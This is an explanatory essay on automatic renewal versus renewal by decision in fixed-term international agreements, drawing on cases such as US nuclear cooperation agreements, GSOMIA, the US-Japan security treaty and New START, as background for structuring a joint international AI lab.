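# Automatic renewal and renewal by decision in fixed-term international agreements, and the choice for a joint AI lab

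## What a fixed term is and the two ways of renewing it

Many international agreements run for a stated number of years. A clause near the end of the text usually settles what happens after that, following one of two rules. Under automatic renewal, the agreement continues unless a party gives notice that it wants to stop. Under renewal by decision, the agreement ends unless the parties decide to extend it. Governments would face the same choice if they founded a joint AI lab for a fixed term. Such a lab would be an organisation that several states own and oversee, and it would itself develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems.

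The United States has used both rules in otherwise similar agreements. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires a framework agreement with a foreign partner before significant civil nuclear cooperation, such as the export of reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel. These are usually called "123 agreements". Vietnam and Argentina each have one with a first term of 30 years.

Vietnam's nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States entered into force on 3 October 2014, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026). It lasts 30 years and then continues for further periods of five years each, as President Barack Obama explained in his message to Congress, which opens the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* with Vietnam (2014). Either government can end it when the 30 years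 are up or when any later five-year period ends, by giving six months' written notice. If neither gives notice in time to end it in October 2044, it continues to October 2049.

The *Agreement for Cooperation* between the United States and Argentina (1996), by contrast, is renewed only by decision. Article 14 sets a term of thirty years, which the two governments can extend for further periods they agree on, each following its own domestic requirements. The term began on 16 October 1997, so the agreement ends on 16 October 2027 unless they extend it or bring a new one into force first. They do not seem to be planning an extension. In the *Joint Statement following the 19th Meeting of the U.S.-Argentina Joint Standing Committee* (2026), which the Argentine Foreign Ministry published that March, they committed to finishing a new agreement to replace the old one.

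### The vocabulary

A fixed term is a stated period after which an agreement ends unless it is renewed, either automatically or by decision. The default is what happens to the agreement if nobody takes a valid step before the deadline. For example, a notice that reaches the other government five months before the end of the Vietnam agreement's first term is too late to be valid, so the agreement renews as if nobody had written.

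The notice window is the period in which a party that does not want automatic renewal must say so. For Vietnam's first term, it closes in early April 2044. If no party gives notice before the window closes, the agreement renews automatically, and each such renewal is called a rollover. Lawyers also use "tacit renewal" or "evergreen clause" for automatic renewal, and some writers call renewal by decision "affirmative reauthorization". An agreement lapses when its term ends without renewal.

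Unlike declining to renew, withdrawal is one party's exit under a separate clause, and it is usually possible before the term ends. Under Vietnam's agreement, either government can give six months' notice to prevent renewal at the end of a period, but it can also terminate on one year's written notice. This makes missing the renewal deadline much less serious. If a government misses the April 2044 deadline and gives its one-year notice the following week, the agreement ends in April 2045 instead of October 2044. Without the withdrawal clause, that government would be bound until 2049.

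The Argentine agreement does not let either government leave at will. Under Article 11, a government can terminate the agreement if the other breaks the rules on storage and retransfer, reprocessing and enrichment, physical protection, peaceful use or safeguards, or if the other terminates, abrogates or materially violates its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States can also terminate if Argentina detonates a nuclear explosive device. Of the two agreements, the Argentine one ends by itself but is harder to leave early. The renewal rule and the withdrawal clause are separate choices, and both affect how firmly an agreement binds its parties.

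An "expiry date" in a list of agreements can also mislead. Kerr and Nikitin give 17 July 2018 as the expiration of the US agreement with Japan, but note in the next column that the agreement remains in force until a party terminates it. That date marks the end of a guaranteed first term, whereas the date for Argentina marks the end of the agreement.

### What treaty law leaves to the clause

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that codifies how states make and end treaties, has no general rule on whether a fixed-term agreement continues or ends when its term runs out. Article 54 allows an agreement to end as its own provisions lay down, or at any time by consent of all the parties, so the outcome depends on the clause the negotiators wrote. Negotiators get little help from the standard references. Kouroutakis (2022), in *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their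 Consequences for EU Law*, a study for the European Parliament, found no reference to expiry clauses of this kind in the Convention or in the United Nations' handbook on the final clauses of treaties.

The parties can override any of these rules if they all agree. If both governments want to end Vietnam's agreement early, they can do so without waiting for a window, and if both want to keep Argentina's, they can extend it. A single government that wants to leave can also do so at the end of the term under either rule, by sending a notice under automatic renewal or by declining to agree under renewal by decision. With two parties, the default therefore changes the outcome only when both would accept continuation or are undecided, and nobody completes the necessary step in time.

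Article 56 of the Convention covers agreements that have no provision on ending. In her 2016 book *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos reads it as a presumption against any right to leave such an agreement, and treats indefinite duration as the starting point of customary international law. On that reading, states that write a fixed term are deliberately departing from the normal position.

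A stated number of years can be a minimum or a maximum, depending on the rest of the clause, so the number alone does not show whether an agreement ends by default. The Montreux Convention of 1936, which governs passage through the Turkish Straits, was to remain in force for twenty years from its entry into force. The Argentine clause has almost the same wording. The Montreux Convention did not expire automatically when the twenty years ended, so Kouroutakis classes the provision as a "duration clause", which guarantees a minimum period of validity. By contrast, the Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community, signed in 1951 for fifty years, expired for all its members at once in 2002.

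### Five kinds of clause

Renewal clauses are worded in more than two ways. The table sorts them by who has to act and what happens if nobody does. The country examples are Section 123 agreements, with renewal terms as Kerr and Nikitin list them.

| Clause | Example | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive fixed periods | Vietnam: five-year periods after the first 30 years | A party that wants to stop, by notice before the current period ends | The agreement rolls over for another period |
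| Indefinite continuation subject to notice | Japan: 30 years, then until a party terminates | A party that wants to stop, by notice once the first term is over | The agreement continues with no new end date |
| Extension by consent of all | Argentina, Brazil | Every party, by agreeing to an extension | The agreement lapses |
| Extension by vote | None: a 123 agreement has only two parties | Enough members to reach the required majority | The agreement lapses |
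| Silence on renewal | China, Russia, United Arab Emirates | Every party, by concluding a new agreement | The agreement lapses |

Successive periods and indefinite continuation are both forms of automatic renewal, but they differ in when a party can leave. Successive periods create recurring exit dates, five years apart in Vietnam's case and ten in India's, and a party that misses one may have to wait for the next. Indefinite continuation has no such dates. A separate withdrawal clause like Vietnam's makes this difference small.

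The other wordings all amount to renewal by decision, but they differ in how much the parties have to do. If the clause allows extension by consent, the parties can extend the existing agreement. If the agreement doesn't mention renewal, they have to do more, at least in American practice. When a 123 agreement specifies no renewal terms, the governments have to negotiate a new agreement and submit it to Congress for review, even if the original negotiators never discussed renewal.

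Extension by vote differs from extension by unanimous agreement only when there are three or more members, since a majority of two is both of them. It is the only wording in the table that lets a group of members extend an agreement over the objections of others. The clause must therefore specify what majority is needed and whether the objectors remain bound. Automatic renewal raises a similar problem in larger groups, because the text must specify whether one member's notice ends the agreement for everyone or only for that member.

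Some recent clauses fit the table less neatly. The agreements with the Philippines and Singapore, both in force since 2024, require discussions on extension to begin at least two years before expiry. Singapore's agreement expires on 12 December 2054, so its talks must begin by 12 December 2052. This duty gives some protection against forgetting the date, but none of the terms that Kerr and Nikitin report would keep either agreement in force if the talks failed or were still under way at expiry.

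### Two meanings of "sunset clause"

The phrase "sunset clause", which much of the writing on this subject uses, has two nearly opposite meanings. Kouroutakis uses the older one, a provision under which a treaty lapses automatically on a fixed date or after a set period. This sense comes from American politics of the 1970s, when the campaign group Common Cause proposed, after the Watergate scandal, that laws should expire unless legislators renewed them.

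Investment lawyers use "sunset clause" or "survival clause" for a provision that extends a treaty's protection after termination, for investments made while the treaty was in force (Letizia 2022, *The EU Termination Agreement and Sunset Clauses*). Under such a clause in the Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral agreement on energy investment and trade, a state that withdraws must continue to protect existing investments for 20 years. So a "twenty-year sunset clause" can mean that a treaty ends after twenty years or that its obligations continue for twenty years after a state leaves. Kouroutakis uses the phrase in both senses, and writes that most bilateral investment treaties contain two sunset clauses, a short one that ends the treaty for the governments and for future investors, and a longer one for investments already made. "Expiry clause" for an end date and "survival clause" for obligations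 after the end are safer terms.

The Argentine agreement has both a fixed term and a survival clause. Article 14(1) sets the term at thirty years. Under Article 14(2), the controls on storage, retransfer, reprocessing, enrichment, physical protection, peaceful use and safeguards continue after expiry for as long as any of the transferred material or equipment remains under the control of the country concerned, or until both governments agree that it no longer has any relevant nuclear use. If the agreement lapses in October 2027, the legal basis for significant new exports will end, but the restrictions on everything already delivered will remain. The default in the renewal clause therefore governs future cooperation, and a survival clause can separately protect the terms the parties least want to end abruptly.

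### How common fixed terms are

International agreements usually have a fixed term. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) reports that more than half of a random sample of 234 agreements have a finite duration. She drew the sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's register of agreements, for her research programme, the Continent of International Law. The agreements cover economics, the environment, human rights and security, and date from 1925 to 2004, with more than two-thirds from between 1970 and 1999. The proportion with a finite duration varies greatly by subject. It is just over half for environmental agreements and over 80 percent for economic ones. Koremenos attributes this pattern to uncertainty about how the gains from cooperation will develop.

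These percentages count agreements with a finite term, without separating terms that roll over from terms that lapse. They therefore don't show how common automatic renewal is, and the 80 percent is not the share of agreements that end unless somebody acts. The agreements sampled also differ from an agreement to create a joint laboratory. Their subjects range from agricultural commodities and investment to disarmament and defence, with no category for joint research, and the average agreement does not create an intergovernmental body. Letting a commodity agreement expire has much smaller consequences than letting an organisation with staff, buildings and computers expire.

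A lapse also does not mean that cooperation has failed. Koremenos made this point in reply to the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, who had measured the durability of American agreements by how long they stayed on the official list of treaties in force. She noted that many finite agreements are followed by another on the same subject. The United States and Taiwan concluded four agreements on sales of surplus farm products between 1957 and 1967, with the goods and quantities changing each time. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which divided the export market into national quotas, had successors in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Koremenos calculates that Brazil's share of the total quota fell from 39.2 percent under the first agreement to 30.8 percent under the last. Each of these agreements ended as a treaty, but the coffee trade had a quota system for most of a generation, and each expiry gave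 the growing African producers a chance to bargain for a larger share.

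## How automatic renewal works and how parties stop it

Every time a coffee agreement expired, its members had to negotiate the quotas again. Automatic renewal removes that scheduled negotiation. The parties can still leave or reopen the terms, but one of them must first send a notice. The renewal clause determines when the notice must arrive, what form it takes and whom it affects.

### The parts of the clause

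A typical clause sets a first term during which no party can use the clause to leave. The length of this term is often a compromise between a party that fears the other will leave and one that fears being locked in. The 1960 security treaty between the United States and Japan got its ten-year first term through such a compromise, according to *安保条約の条約期限に関する考察（二・完）* (Kaji [鍛治], 2020), a Japanese-language history of the treaty's duration clause. Japan wanted the right to end the treaty by its own decision, as an equal. The United States accepted this but insisted on ten guaranteed years first. The Japanese prime minister, Nobusuke Kishi, also wanted a fixed term, but he seems to have seen it as a timetable for negotiating a better treaty afterwards.

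Renewal clauses usually set only the last day of the notice window, counting back from the end of the current period. The 1997 friendship treaty between Ukraine and Russia required six months' notice. The General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA), an intelligence-sharing agreement between Japan and South Korea, requires ninety days' notice. The US-Japan security treaty instead has a window that opened after the first ten years and has no closing date.

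The notice must also take the right form. GSOMIA, the 2016 *Agreement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the Republic of Korea*, requires a government to notify the other in writing and through the diplomatic channel (Article 21(3), text published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan). A press conference or a vote in parliament is not enough. The government does not have to give reasons.

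The longer the renewed period, the longer a late notice delays a government's exit. Suppose an agreement renews for periods of length L and requires notice at least a time n before a period ends. If a government decides to leave when more than n remains of the current period, it leaves when that period ends. If less remains, it must also remain for the whole of the next period. The wait is therefore between n and L + n, and it averages n + L/2 if the decision is equally likely to fall on any day. Under indefinite continuation there is no next period, so the wait is always n.

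| Agreement, after its first term | Renewed period | Notice | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine-Russia friendship treaty | Ten years | Six months | Six months | Ten and a half years | Five and a half years |
| GSOMIA | One year | Ninety days | Ninety days | One year and ninety days | About nine months |
| US-Japan security treaty | None | One year | One year | One year | One year |

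GSOMIA is usually quicker to leave than the security treaty. But a South Korean government that decides to leave in early September, just after the notice window has closed, must wait more than fourteen months, while a Japanese government can always leave the security treaty in twelve. If an agreement with a similar window renewed for ten years at a time, a party that just missed the window would have to wait more than ten years.

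In a bilateral agreement, one party's notice ends the agreement for both. When there are more members, the drafters have to choose whether one party's notice ends the whole agreement or only that party's membership. Under Article 13 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's founding treaty, a member that gives notice leaves after a year and the alliance continues without it. Under Article 28 of the Montreux Convention, a single party's notice would end the whole convention two years later, and the parties would have to meet to negotiate a new one. Unless the treaty says otherwise, Article 55 of the Vienna Convention provides that a multilateral treaty does not end merely because departures have left it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force. An agreement that renews automatically can therefore continue with only a few of its original members.

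### Ukraine's notice to Russia

Ukraine and Russia signed their Treaty on Friendship, Cooperation and Partnership on 31 May 1997. Each promised to respect the other's territory and the existing border. According to *Ukraine Withdraws from Friendship Treaty with Russia*, an explainer by the Polish think tank PISM, the treaty entered into force on 1 April 1999 for ten years and renewed for further ten-year periods unless a party withdrew at least six months before the current one ended. The first deadline fell around the start of October 2008. Neither party withdrew by then, so the treaty was renewed until April 2019.

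Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, halfway through the second period. DW's *Ukraine to ditch Russian friendship treaty* reports that Kyiv considered the annexation and the covert war in the Donbas gross violations of the treaty, and that Ukrainians began to ask whether their country should withdraw. Ukraine could not use the renewal clause to leave for another five years. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a state invoke the other side's material breach to end a bilateral treaty, but the state has to assert the breach and defend the claim, which a notice against renewal did not require.

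To stop the next automatic renewal, Ukraine had to notify Russia by about the start of October 2018. Its National Security and Defense Council decided against renewal on 6 September, and President Petro Poroshenko enacted the decision on 17 September, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine sends note to Russia on non-extension of friendship treaty*. The foreign ministry sent its note to Russia on 21 September, about ten days before the deadline. Parliament did not pass the law ending the treaty until 6 December, two months after the deadline, and the president signed it four days later, according to the timeline in Ukrinform's *Ukraine-Russia friendship treaty expires*. If Ukraine had waited for parliament before notifying Russia, the treaty would have renewed automatically until April 2029.

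The renewal rule made little difference in 2018, because Ukraine had decided to leave. It mattered ten years earlier, when silence was enough to commit both governments for another decade. Renewal also did little to achieve the treaty's purpose. After the 2009 rollover, the promise to respect the border remained legally binding until 2019, but Russia still annexed Crimea.

### South Korea's suspended notice

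South Korea and Japan signed GSOMIA on 23 November 2016, mainly because of North Korea's missiles. It runs for only one year at a time, whereas South Korea's other military information agreements either run for five years or specify no period (Yang, *Korea-Japan Summit... Tense Anticipation Over GSOMIA Normalization*). The deadline for giving notice therefore falls every August, and in August 2019 the two governments were quarrelling.

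South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered compensation for victims of Japan's colonial rule, but Tokyo insisted that a 1965 treaty had resolved the matter, according to DW's *Japan's Abe decries Seoul ending intel deal*. Japan tightened its controls on exports of chip materials and then, in August, removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners. Seoul wanted to respond, and it had until 24 August to give notice that it would end the intelligence deal.

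On 22 August, Kim You-geun, deputy director of the presidential national security office, announced that South Korea would end the agreement, citing a "grave change" in the conditions for security cooperation (The Korea Times, 2019). South Korea gave formal notice on 23 August, one day before the deadline. If GSOMIA had had five-year terms like the others, its first exit date would have been in November 2021, and Seoul would have had to find another way to retaliate.

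The ninety-day wait saved GSOMIA after South Korea gave notice in time to stop its automatic renewal. During the wait, the United States pressed hard for the pact, and on 22 November, hours before it was due to end, South Korea announced that it was suspending the effect of its notice, according to Levant News' *Seoul decides to keep Japanese military intelligence pact*. It informed Japan in writing, according to Arab News Japan. Seoul also halted its case against the export controls at the World Trade Organization, and the two governments agreed to hold talks.

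Article 21 has no provision for suspending a notice, so the legal effect of Seoul's suspension was unclear. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice of termination before it takes effect, but Seoul had only suspended its notice. *The GSOMIA Extension* (2019), in the Japanese newspaper The Sankei News, treated the agreement as renewed for another year. On that reading, South Korea could not leave before November 2020 and would have to give a fresh notice by August. South Korea maintained that it could end the agreement "at any time", presumably by reviving the old notice. It let the August 2020 deadline pass without comment, as Asia Business Daily's *Drifting GSOMIA* reported. On the Sankei reading, that silence committed both governments until November 2021, while on South Korea's it changed nothing.

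Seoul did not resolve the matter until March 2023. Japan lifted the export controls, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared GSOMIA fully normal again, and his government withdrew both 2019 notes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Complete Normalization of 'Korea-Japan GSOMIA'*. By then, an agreement with a one-year term had spent more than three years in a status its text does not provide for. A clause stating whether and how a party can withdraw its notice would have prevented this.

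Once the immediate crisis was over, automatic renewal did help, because Seoul could keep a contested agreement by doing nothing. Kathryn Botto, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Matsuo in 2020 that a positive statement on renewal "would have drawn more political attention". Under renewal by decision, Seoul would have had to sign an extension with Japan every year while the dispute went on, and either government could have made its signature conditional on something else.

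A lapse would also have done limited damage. Article 21(4) requires both governments, after the agreement ends, to keep protecting the secrets they have already received. Seoul also planned to keep sharing intelligence through a three-way channel with the United States. Because the notice put only future direct exchanges at risk, Seoul stood to lose fairly little by issuing it.

### The US-Japan security treaty in 1970

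The security treaty has no annual deadline. Article X, in the copy published by the CIA, keeps the treaty in force until both governments consider that United Nations arrangements provide adequately for peace in the area around Japan. But after ten years, either government may give notice, and the treaty ends a year later. The ten years ended on 23 June 1970. Neither government had to do anything by that day, and if one had given notice immediately, the treaty would still have remained in force until June 1971.

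Newspapers sometimes got this wrong. The Los Angeles Times, in *The World* (1988), described the treaty as having been renewed "on a year-to-year basis since 1970". In fact, the treaty has no yearly renewal that anyone could block. The one year in Article X is the period between notice and termination.

Opponents of the treaty had nevertheless been waiting for 1970. Ten years earlier, Kishi's government had forced the treaty through the Diet, Japan's parliament, and set off protests so large that he resigned. In June 1970 about 25,000 members of left-wing organisations marched in Tokyo, and police arrested more than 200 people. *Rioting In Tokyo* (The Press, 1970) called it the first serious outbreak against the treaty's "automatic continuation". The marchers needed the Japanese government to give notice, which it was unwilling to do.

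Japan deliberately let the US-Japan security treaty continue without amendment in June 1970. Kaji describes an argument within the ruling Liberal Democratic Party that had begun in the mid-1960s. Kishi and his allies wanted to amend Article X to guarantee the treaty for another ten years. An amendment would need the Diet's approval, and Kishi apparently welcomed the debate as a way to build support for revising Japan's pacifist constitution. His opponents in the party, including the future prime minister Masayoshi Ohira, wanted to leave the text alone because they thought that trying to protect the treaty by amending it would endanger it.

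American officials agreed with the opponents. A policy paper of May 1966 compared the treaty to Pandora's box, since even an amendment that changed only the term would expose the compromises of 1960 to attack in both legislatures. Takeshi Yasukawa, the Japanese diplomat who drafted the Foreign Ministry's position, later gave similar reasons: a Diet vote might bring back the riots, and the US Senate might demand that Japan carry more of the military burden. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato and US Secretary of State Dean Rusk effectively settled the matter when they met in July 1966.

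The new Nixon administration reopened the question in April 1969 and again chose automatic continuation, after comparing it with a revised treaty and a new fixed term. Japan could then leave at a year's notice, but the administration thought this unlikely and accepted the risk. That November the two leaders publicly affirmed their intention "firmly to maintain the Treaty", in the *Joint Statement of Japanese Prime Minister Eisaku Sato and U.S. President Richard Nixon* (1969), from "The World and Japan" Database. Sato's party then won a general election in December with automatic continuation in its platform.

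If Article X had resembled the clause in Argentina's nuclear agreement, the treaty would have ended in June 1970 unless both governments extended it, and Japan's government would have needed the Diet vote it was trying to avoid. It had just won an election and might well have won that vote too. Automatic continuation therefore probably affected how politically difficult it was to keep the treaty more than whether the treaty was kept. It also meant that the Diet never voted on whether to continue the treaty, although voters had at least heard the issue raised.

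The United States had governed the Japanese island of Okinawa since the Second World War. As 1970 approached, officials in both countries feared that anger over this would feed a campaign to end the treaty as soon as notice became possible. Kaji argues that this fear helped to speed up the 1969 agreement to return the island. So a date on which a party only gains the right to leave can push governments to deal with a grievance, even when they do not intend to leave.

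Japan has never moved to end the treaty in the decades since. Kaji thinks one of several reasons was that the treaty had no further fixed dates. A fixed date prompts both sides to weigh up the agreement, possibly in a bad year, when the drawbacks seem larger than the benefits. GSOMIA, which had a yearly deadline, had this problem.

### What happens to most investment treaties

Agreements that renew quietly don't make the news, so famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. Bilateral investment treaties (BITs), in which two states promise to protect each other's investors, are more useful because there are thousands of them and UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, tracks their status.

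Automatic renewal is the norm in these treaties. UNCTAD (2017) sorted 2,009 BITs in force by their renewal clauses. About two-thirds (1,313) continue indefinitely after the first term, and the other 696 renew for successive fixed periods, so none of them ends by default. The sample slightly overstates how common automatic renewal is, because it excludes treaties that had already lapsed.

UNCTAD counts clauses, treaties and terminations but not rollovers, so the number of rollovers has to be estimated. UNCTAD's *International Investment Policymaking in Transition* (2013) calculated that by the end of that year more than 1,300 BITs would have reached the stage where a party could terminate or renegotiate them at any time. For treaties that continue indefinitely, this stage begins after the first term. (The similarity to the 1,313 above, which counts treaties with a type of clause, is a coincidence.)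 A UNCTAD note of December 2025 counted at least 592 terminations by the end of 2024, about 70 percent of them in the previous decade. That leaves roughly 180 in all the years before.

Based on these two figures, about seven in eight treaties that either ended or passed their first term had carried on. The estimate is rough because the 180 include investment agreements other than BITs, and some may have ended during their first term. It probably understates how often the relationship between the parties continued, since new agreements replaced most of those that governments terminated in those earlier decades.

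Terminations later became more common. UNCTAD expected at least 350 more BITs to reach the end of their first term between 2014 and 2018, and UNCTAD (2018) reported that terminations had outnumbered new agreements for the first time. The number of terminations then jumped between 2020 and 2022, when EU member states jointly ended the BITs between them. Because the governments coordinated these terminations, they are not evidence of how often one party gives notice on its own.

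The termination rate has since fallen back to almost zero. UNCTAD (2024) counted four terminations in 2023 and at least 2,608 investment agreements of all kinds in force at the end of that year, a rate of about one in 650. Four more ended in 2024, and UNCTAD (2025) put the total in force that year at 2,625. Most of the agreements still in force date from the 1990s and 2000s.

### Useful cooperation or outdated terms?

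Defenders of automatic renewal argue that it protects useful cooperation from neglect and passing quarrels. The investment treaty figures make the risk of neglect plausible. If the 350 BITs whose first terms ended between 2014 and 2018 had needed renewal by decision, governments would have had to complete about 70 extensions a year, each approved by both parties. Many treaties would have lapsed because nobody made them a priority that year.

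But a rollover is weak evidence that an agreement is worth having. UNCTAD's count does not distinguish treaties that both governments value from treaties that both have forgotten. The security treaty is one of the few cases where the records show that officials weighed the alternatives and chose to let the treaty continue by saying nothing, and a military alliance was at stake. Few governments are likely to have spent four years considering an ordinary investment treaty.

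The main objection to automatic renewal is that it preserves terms nobody has reconsidered. UNCTAD's 2013 report described the end of a first term as a chance to remove inconsistencies between treaties and update them, but under automatic renewal nobody has to take that chance. More than a decade later, another UNCTAD note (2025) cites a United Nations call to "encourage updating and reforming outdated investment agreements". Governments could reform the agreements despite the renewal clauses, as the EU states showed once they had decided to act, but the clauses never required them to make that decision.

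Renewing an agreement for successive periods at least gives the parties a set date to reconsider it. For most investment treaties, governments instead chose indefinite continuation, which left them without a set date for review.

Parties can also use a notice to bargain for new terms, which weakens the claim that automatic renewal keeps an agreement's terms from changing. Wu (2024) studied how unilateral termination relates to the length of survival clauses in 473 bilateral investment treaties, covering 112 countries and 50 years. Countries that rank higher on performance indicators are more likely to end a treaty unilaterally when its survival clause is longer. Wu suggests that countries with an improved reputation use the threat of exit as leverage. The paper is a workshop draft and the finding is a correlation, so other explanations remain possible. If Wu is right, outdated terms are mainly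 a problem for the weaker party, which cannot risk giving notice and so never gets to renegotiate.

South Korea's experience suggests that giving notice provides limited leverage even to a fairly strong party. Its notice in 2019 brought three months of American pressure and an agreement to hold talks, but Japan did not lift the export controls until 2023. The argument that automatic renewal protects an agreement from temporary quarrels also needs qualifying. Automatic renewal helps when a government is angry but undecided, or would rather not defend the agreement in public. Long periods between exit dates and a delay before notice takes effect protect the agreement from a government angry enough to give notice.

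## How renewal by decision works and how it fails

On 31 January 1979, US President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed two agreements, one that renewed automatically and one that renewed only by decision. The cultural agreement ran for five years and then renewed for another five unless a government gave six months' notice (The American Presidency Project, *Cultural Agreement Between the United States and China*, 1979). The science and technology agreement also ran for five years, but under Article 11 it continues only if both governments agree to extend it (USC US-China Institute, *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange*, 1979). At least twice since then, the science agreement has ended because the governments had not signed an extension in time, and both times they revived it.

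### The parts of the clause

The table compares the science agreement with three nuclear treaties. START I and its successor, New START, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons.

| Agreement | First term | Who must agree to extend | When they must consider it | Extensions available |
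|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 15 years | All parties | At least a year before expiry | Any number, five years each |
| New START | 10 years | Both parties | If either party raises it | One, of up to five years |
| NPT | 25 years | A majority of the parties | At a conference after 25 years | Indefinite, or one or more fixed periods |
| US-China science agreement | 5 years | Both parties | No set date | Any number, of any length |

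START I began with two parties, but the Soviet Union broke up before the treaty entered into force, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited some of its missiles. An extension then needed the agreement of every party, according to *START I*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Under the NPT's majority rule, no single government could veto an extension.

A clause can also require the parties to start considering renewal early. Article XVII of START I (University of Oslo, *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)*) obliged them to meet at least a year before the treaty's fifteen-year term ended. The treaty entered into force on 5 December 1994, so they had to meet by 5 December 2008, a month after Barack Obama's election. George W. Bush's outgoing administration could therefore have fulfilled the duty with six weeks left in office.

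New START has no such deadline. Article XIV requires the parties to consider an extension only if one of them raises the matter (NTI, *New START Treaty*). The Obama administration briefly considered seeking an extension before it left office but never raised it with Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The ten-year term ran from the treaty's entry into force on 5 February 2011, without regard to the political calendar, so it was due to end sixteen days after a US presidential inauguration.

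The two treaties also differ in how often the parties could extend them. START I allowed successive five-year extensions. Article XIV of New START allows an extension "for a period of no more than five years" and does not provide for successive ones. The Russian state news agency TASS describes this as a single extension. The parties could have agreed on one year instead, but it is unclear from the clause whether they could then have extended the treaty again for the other four. That was a good reason to take all five years at once.

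Finally, each government has to follow its own procedures at home. These can be much more demanding in one country than in another, and they do not always require a new vote in the legislature. When Russia and the United States extended New START in 2021, Russia did so through a bill that President Vladimir Putin signed, according to an RT report archived by News Sniffer. The US Senate did not vote again. It had approved the treaty, including the option to extend it, by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) records.

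The US-China science agreement needs even less. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), it is not a treaty that requires Senate ratification, and the executive can extend it with a signature. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would require the State Department to notify them 30 days before renewing it. Such notice gives legislators some oversight, but negotiators have to finish a month earlier.

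### Four reasons for an expired agreement

A list of expired treaties shows which ones the parties did not renew. It doesn't show why, and there are four quite different possibilities.

A government may refuse to renew because it wants to end the agreement or replace it. The parties may all want to continue but fail to agree on the terms. They may agree on an extension but finish the paperwork late. Or the agreement may allow no further extension, even if every party wants one.

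| What happened | Example | Would automatic renewal have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | START I in 2009, probably | No, if the government that wanted it to end gave notice |
| Failure to agree on terms | US-China science agreement in 2024 | Yes, the old terms would have continued during the talks |
| Delay | US-China science agreement in August 2023 | Yes |
| No extension left | New START in 2026 | Only if the clause had allowed further periods |

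These categories can be hard to separate in practice. A government that wants an agreement to lapse can demand terms it knows the other side will reject, or delay answering letters. Under automatic renewal, it would instead have to send a notice and take responsibility for ending the agreement. A government that is content to let the agreement lapse also gains bargaining power as the expiry date approaches.

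### New START's only extension

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. It also provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data. Its first term was due to end on 5 February 2021, and the two governments nearly let it lapse.

For most of his first term, President Donald Trump had few constructive talks with Russia on arms control, according to *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists' account of the treaty's end. In the final months of 2020, he offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused. Joe Biden took office on 20 January and agreed to the full five years without those conditions. The two governments completed the extension on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired.

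Renewal by decision carries the risk that the parties will fail to agree on terms. New START might well have lapsed in 2021 for this reason if Trump had won the 2020 election. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called Biden's extension of the treaty naive and argued that Russia could not be trusted. But the extension gave both countries five more years of limits, and Russia did not suspend the treaty during the first two.

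On 21 February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in the treaty. Putin's conditions for resuming were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that arms control talks include France and Britain. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry (the measurements that missiles transmit during test flights), and the United States responded with similar measures. Article XIV provides for withdrawal but not for suspension, so the treaty's legal status became unclear, as happened with the intelligence pact between Japan and South Korea after 2019.

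Russia seems to have mostly kept to the numerical limits anyway. FAS cites successive State Department reports that found no large-scale activity above them. The 2024 compliance report, however, judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of that year.

On 22 September 2025, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep observing New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired. The offer did not include verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally replied by 4 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, Arms Control Association). Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. The treaty expired on 5 February without an agreement, and Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" the same day.

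The parties had already used the treaty's only extension in 2021, so this was not a deadlock over renewal. Even if Trump and Putin had both wanted another five years, Article XIV gave them no power to agree on it. They would have needed an amendment or a new treaty, and in the United States either would ordinarily need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate again. Putin's offer was for parallel restraint outside the treaty, so neither legislature had to approve it.

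New START could not be extended again in 2026 because its negotiators had decided in 2010 to allow only one extension. START I's clause, which set no limit on the number of extensions, would have let the two governments extend it again. They might still have failed to agree, given Russia's suspension and American complaints about the treaty's scope. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, criticised the treaty the day after it expired for leaving out tactical nuclear weapons, of which Russia has more. Nobody can tell from the expiry whether the two governments would have agreed.

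### What a rollover would have preserved

If New START had renewed automatically for five years at a time, any notice to end it in February 2026 would have had to come from Washington, because Russia was offering to keep the limits. The Trump administration disliked the treaty, but it also failed to answer a written offer for four months. It quite possibly would not have sent a notice either, and the treaty would then have stayed in force.

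A rollover would not have restarted the inspections and data exchanges, which had already stopped. Russia had said since 2023 that its participation was suspended, so by its own account it was observing the limits voluntarily. In practice, the change from treaty obligation to voluntary restraint had therefore begun three years before the treaty expired.

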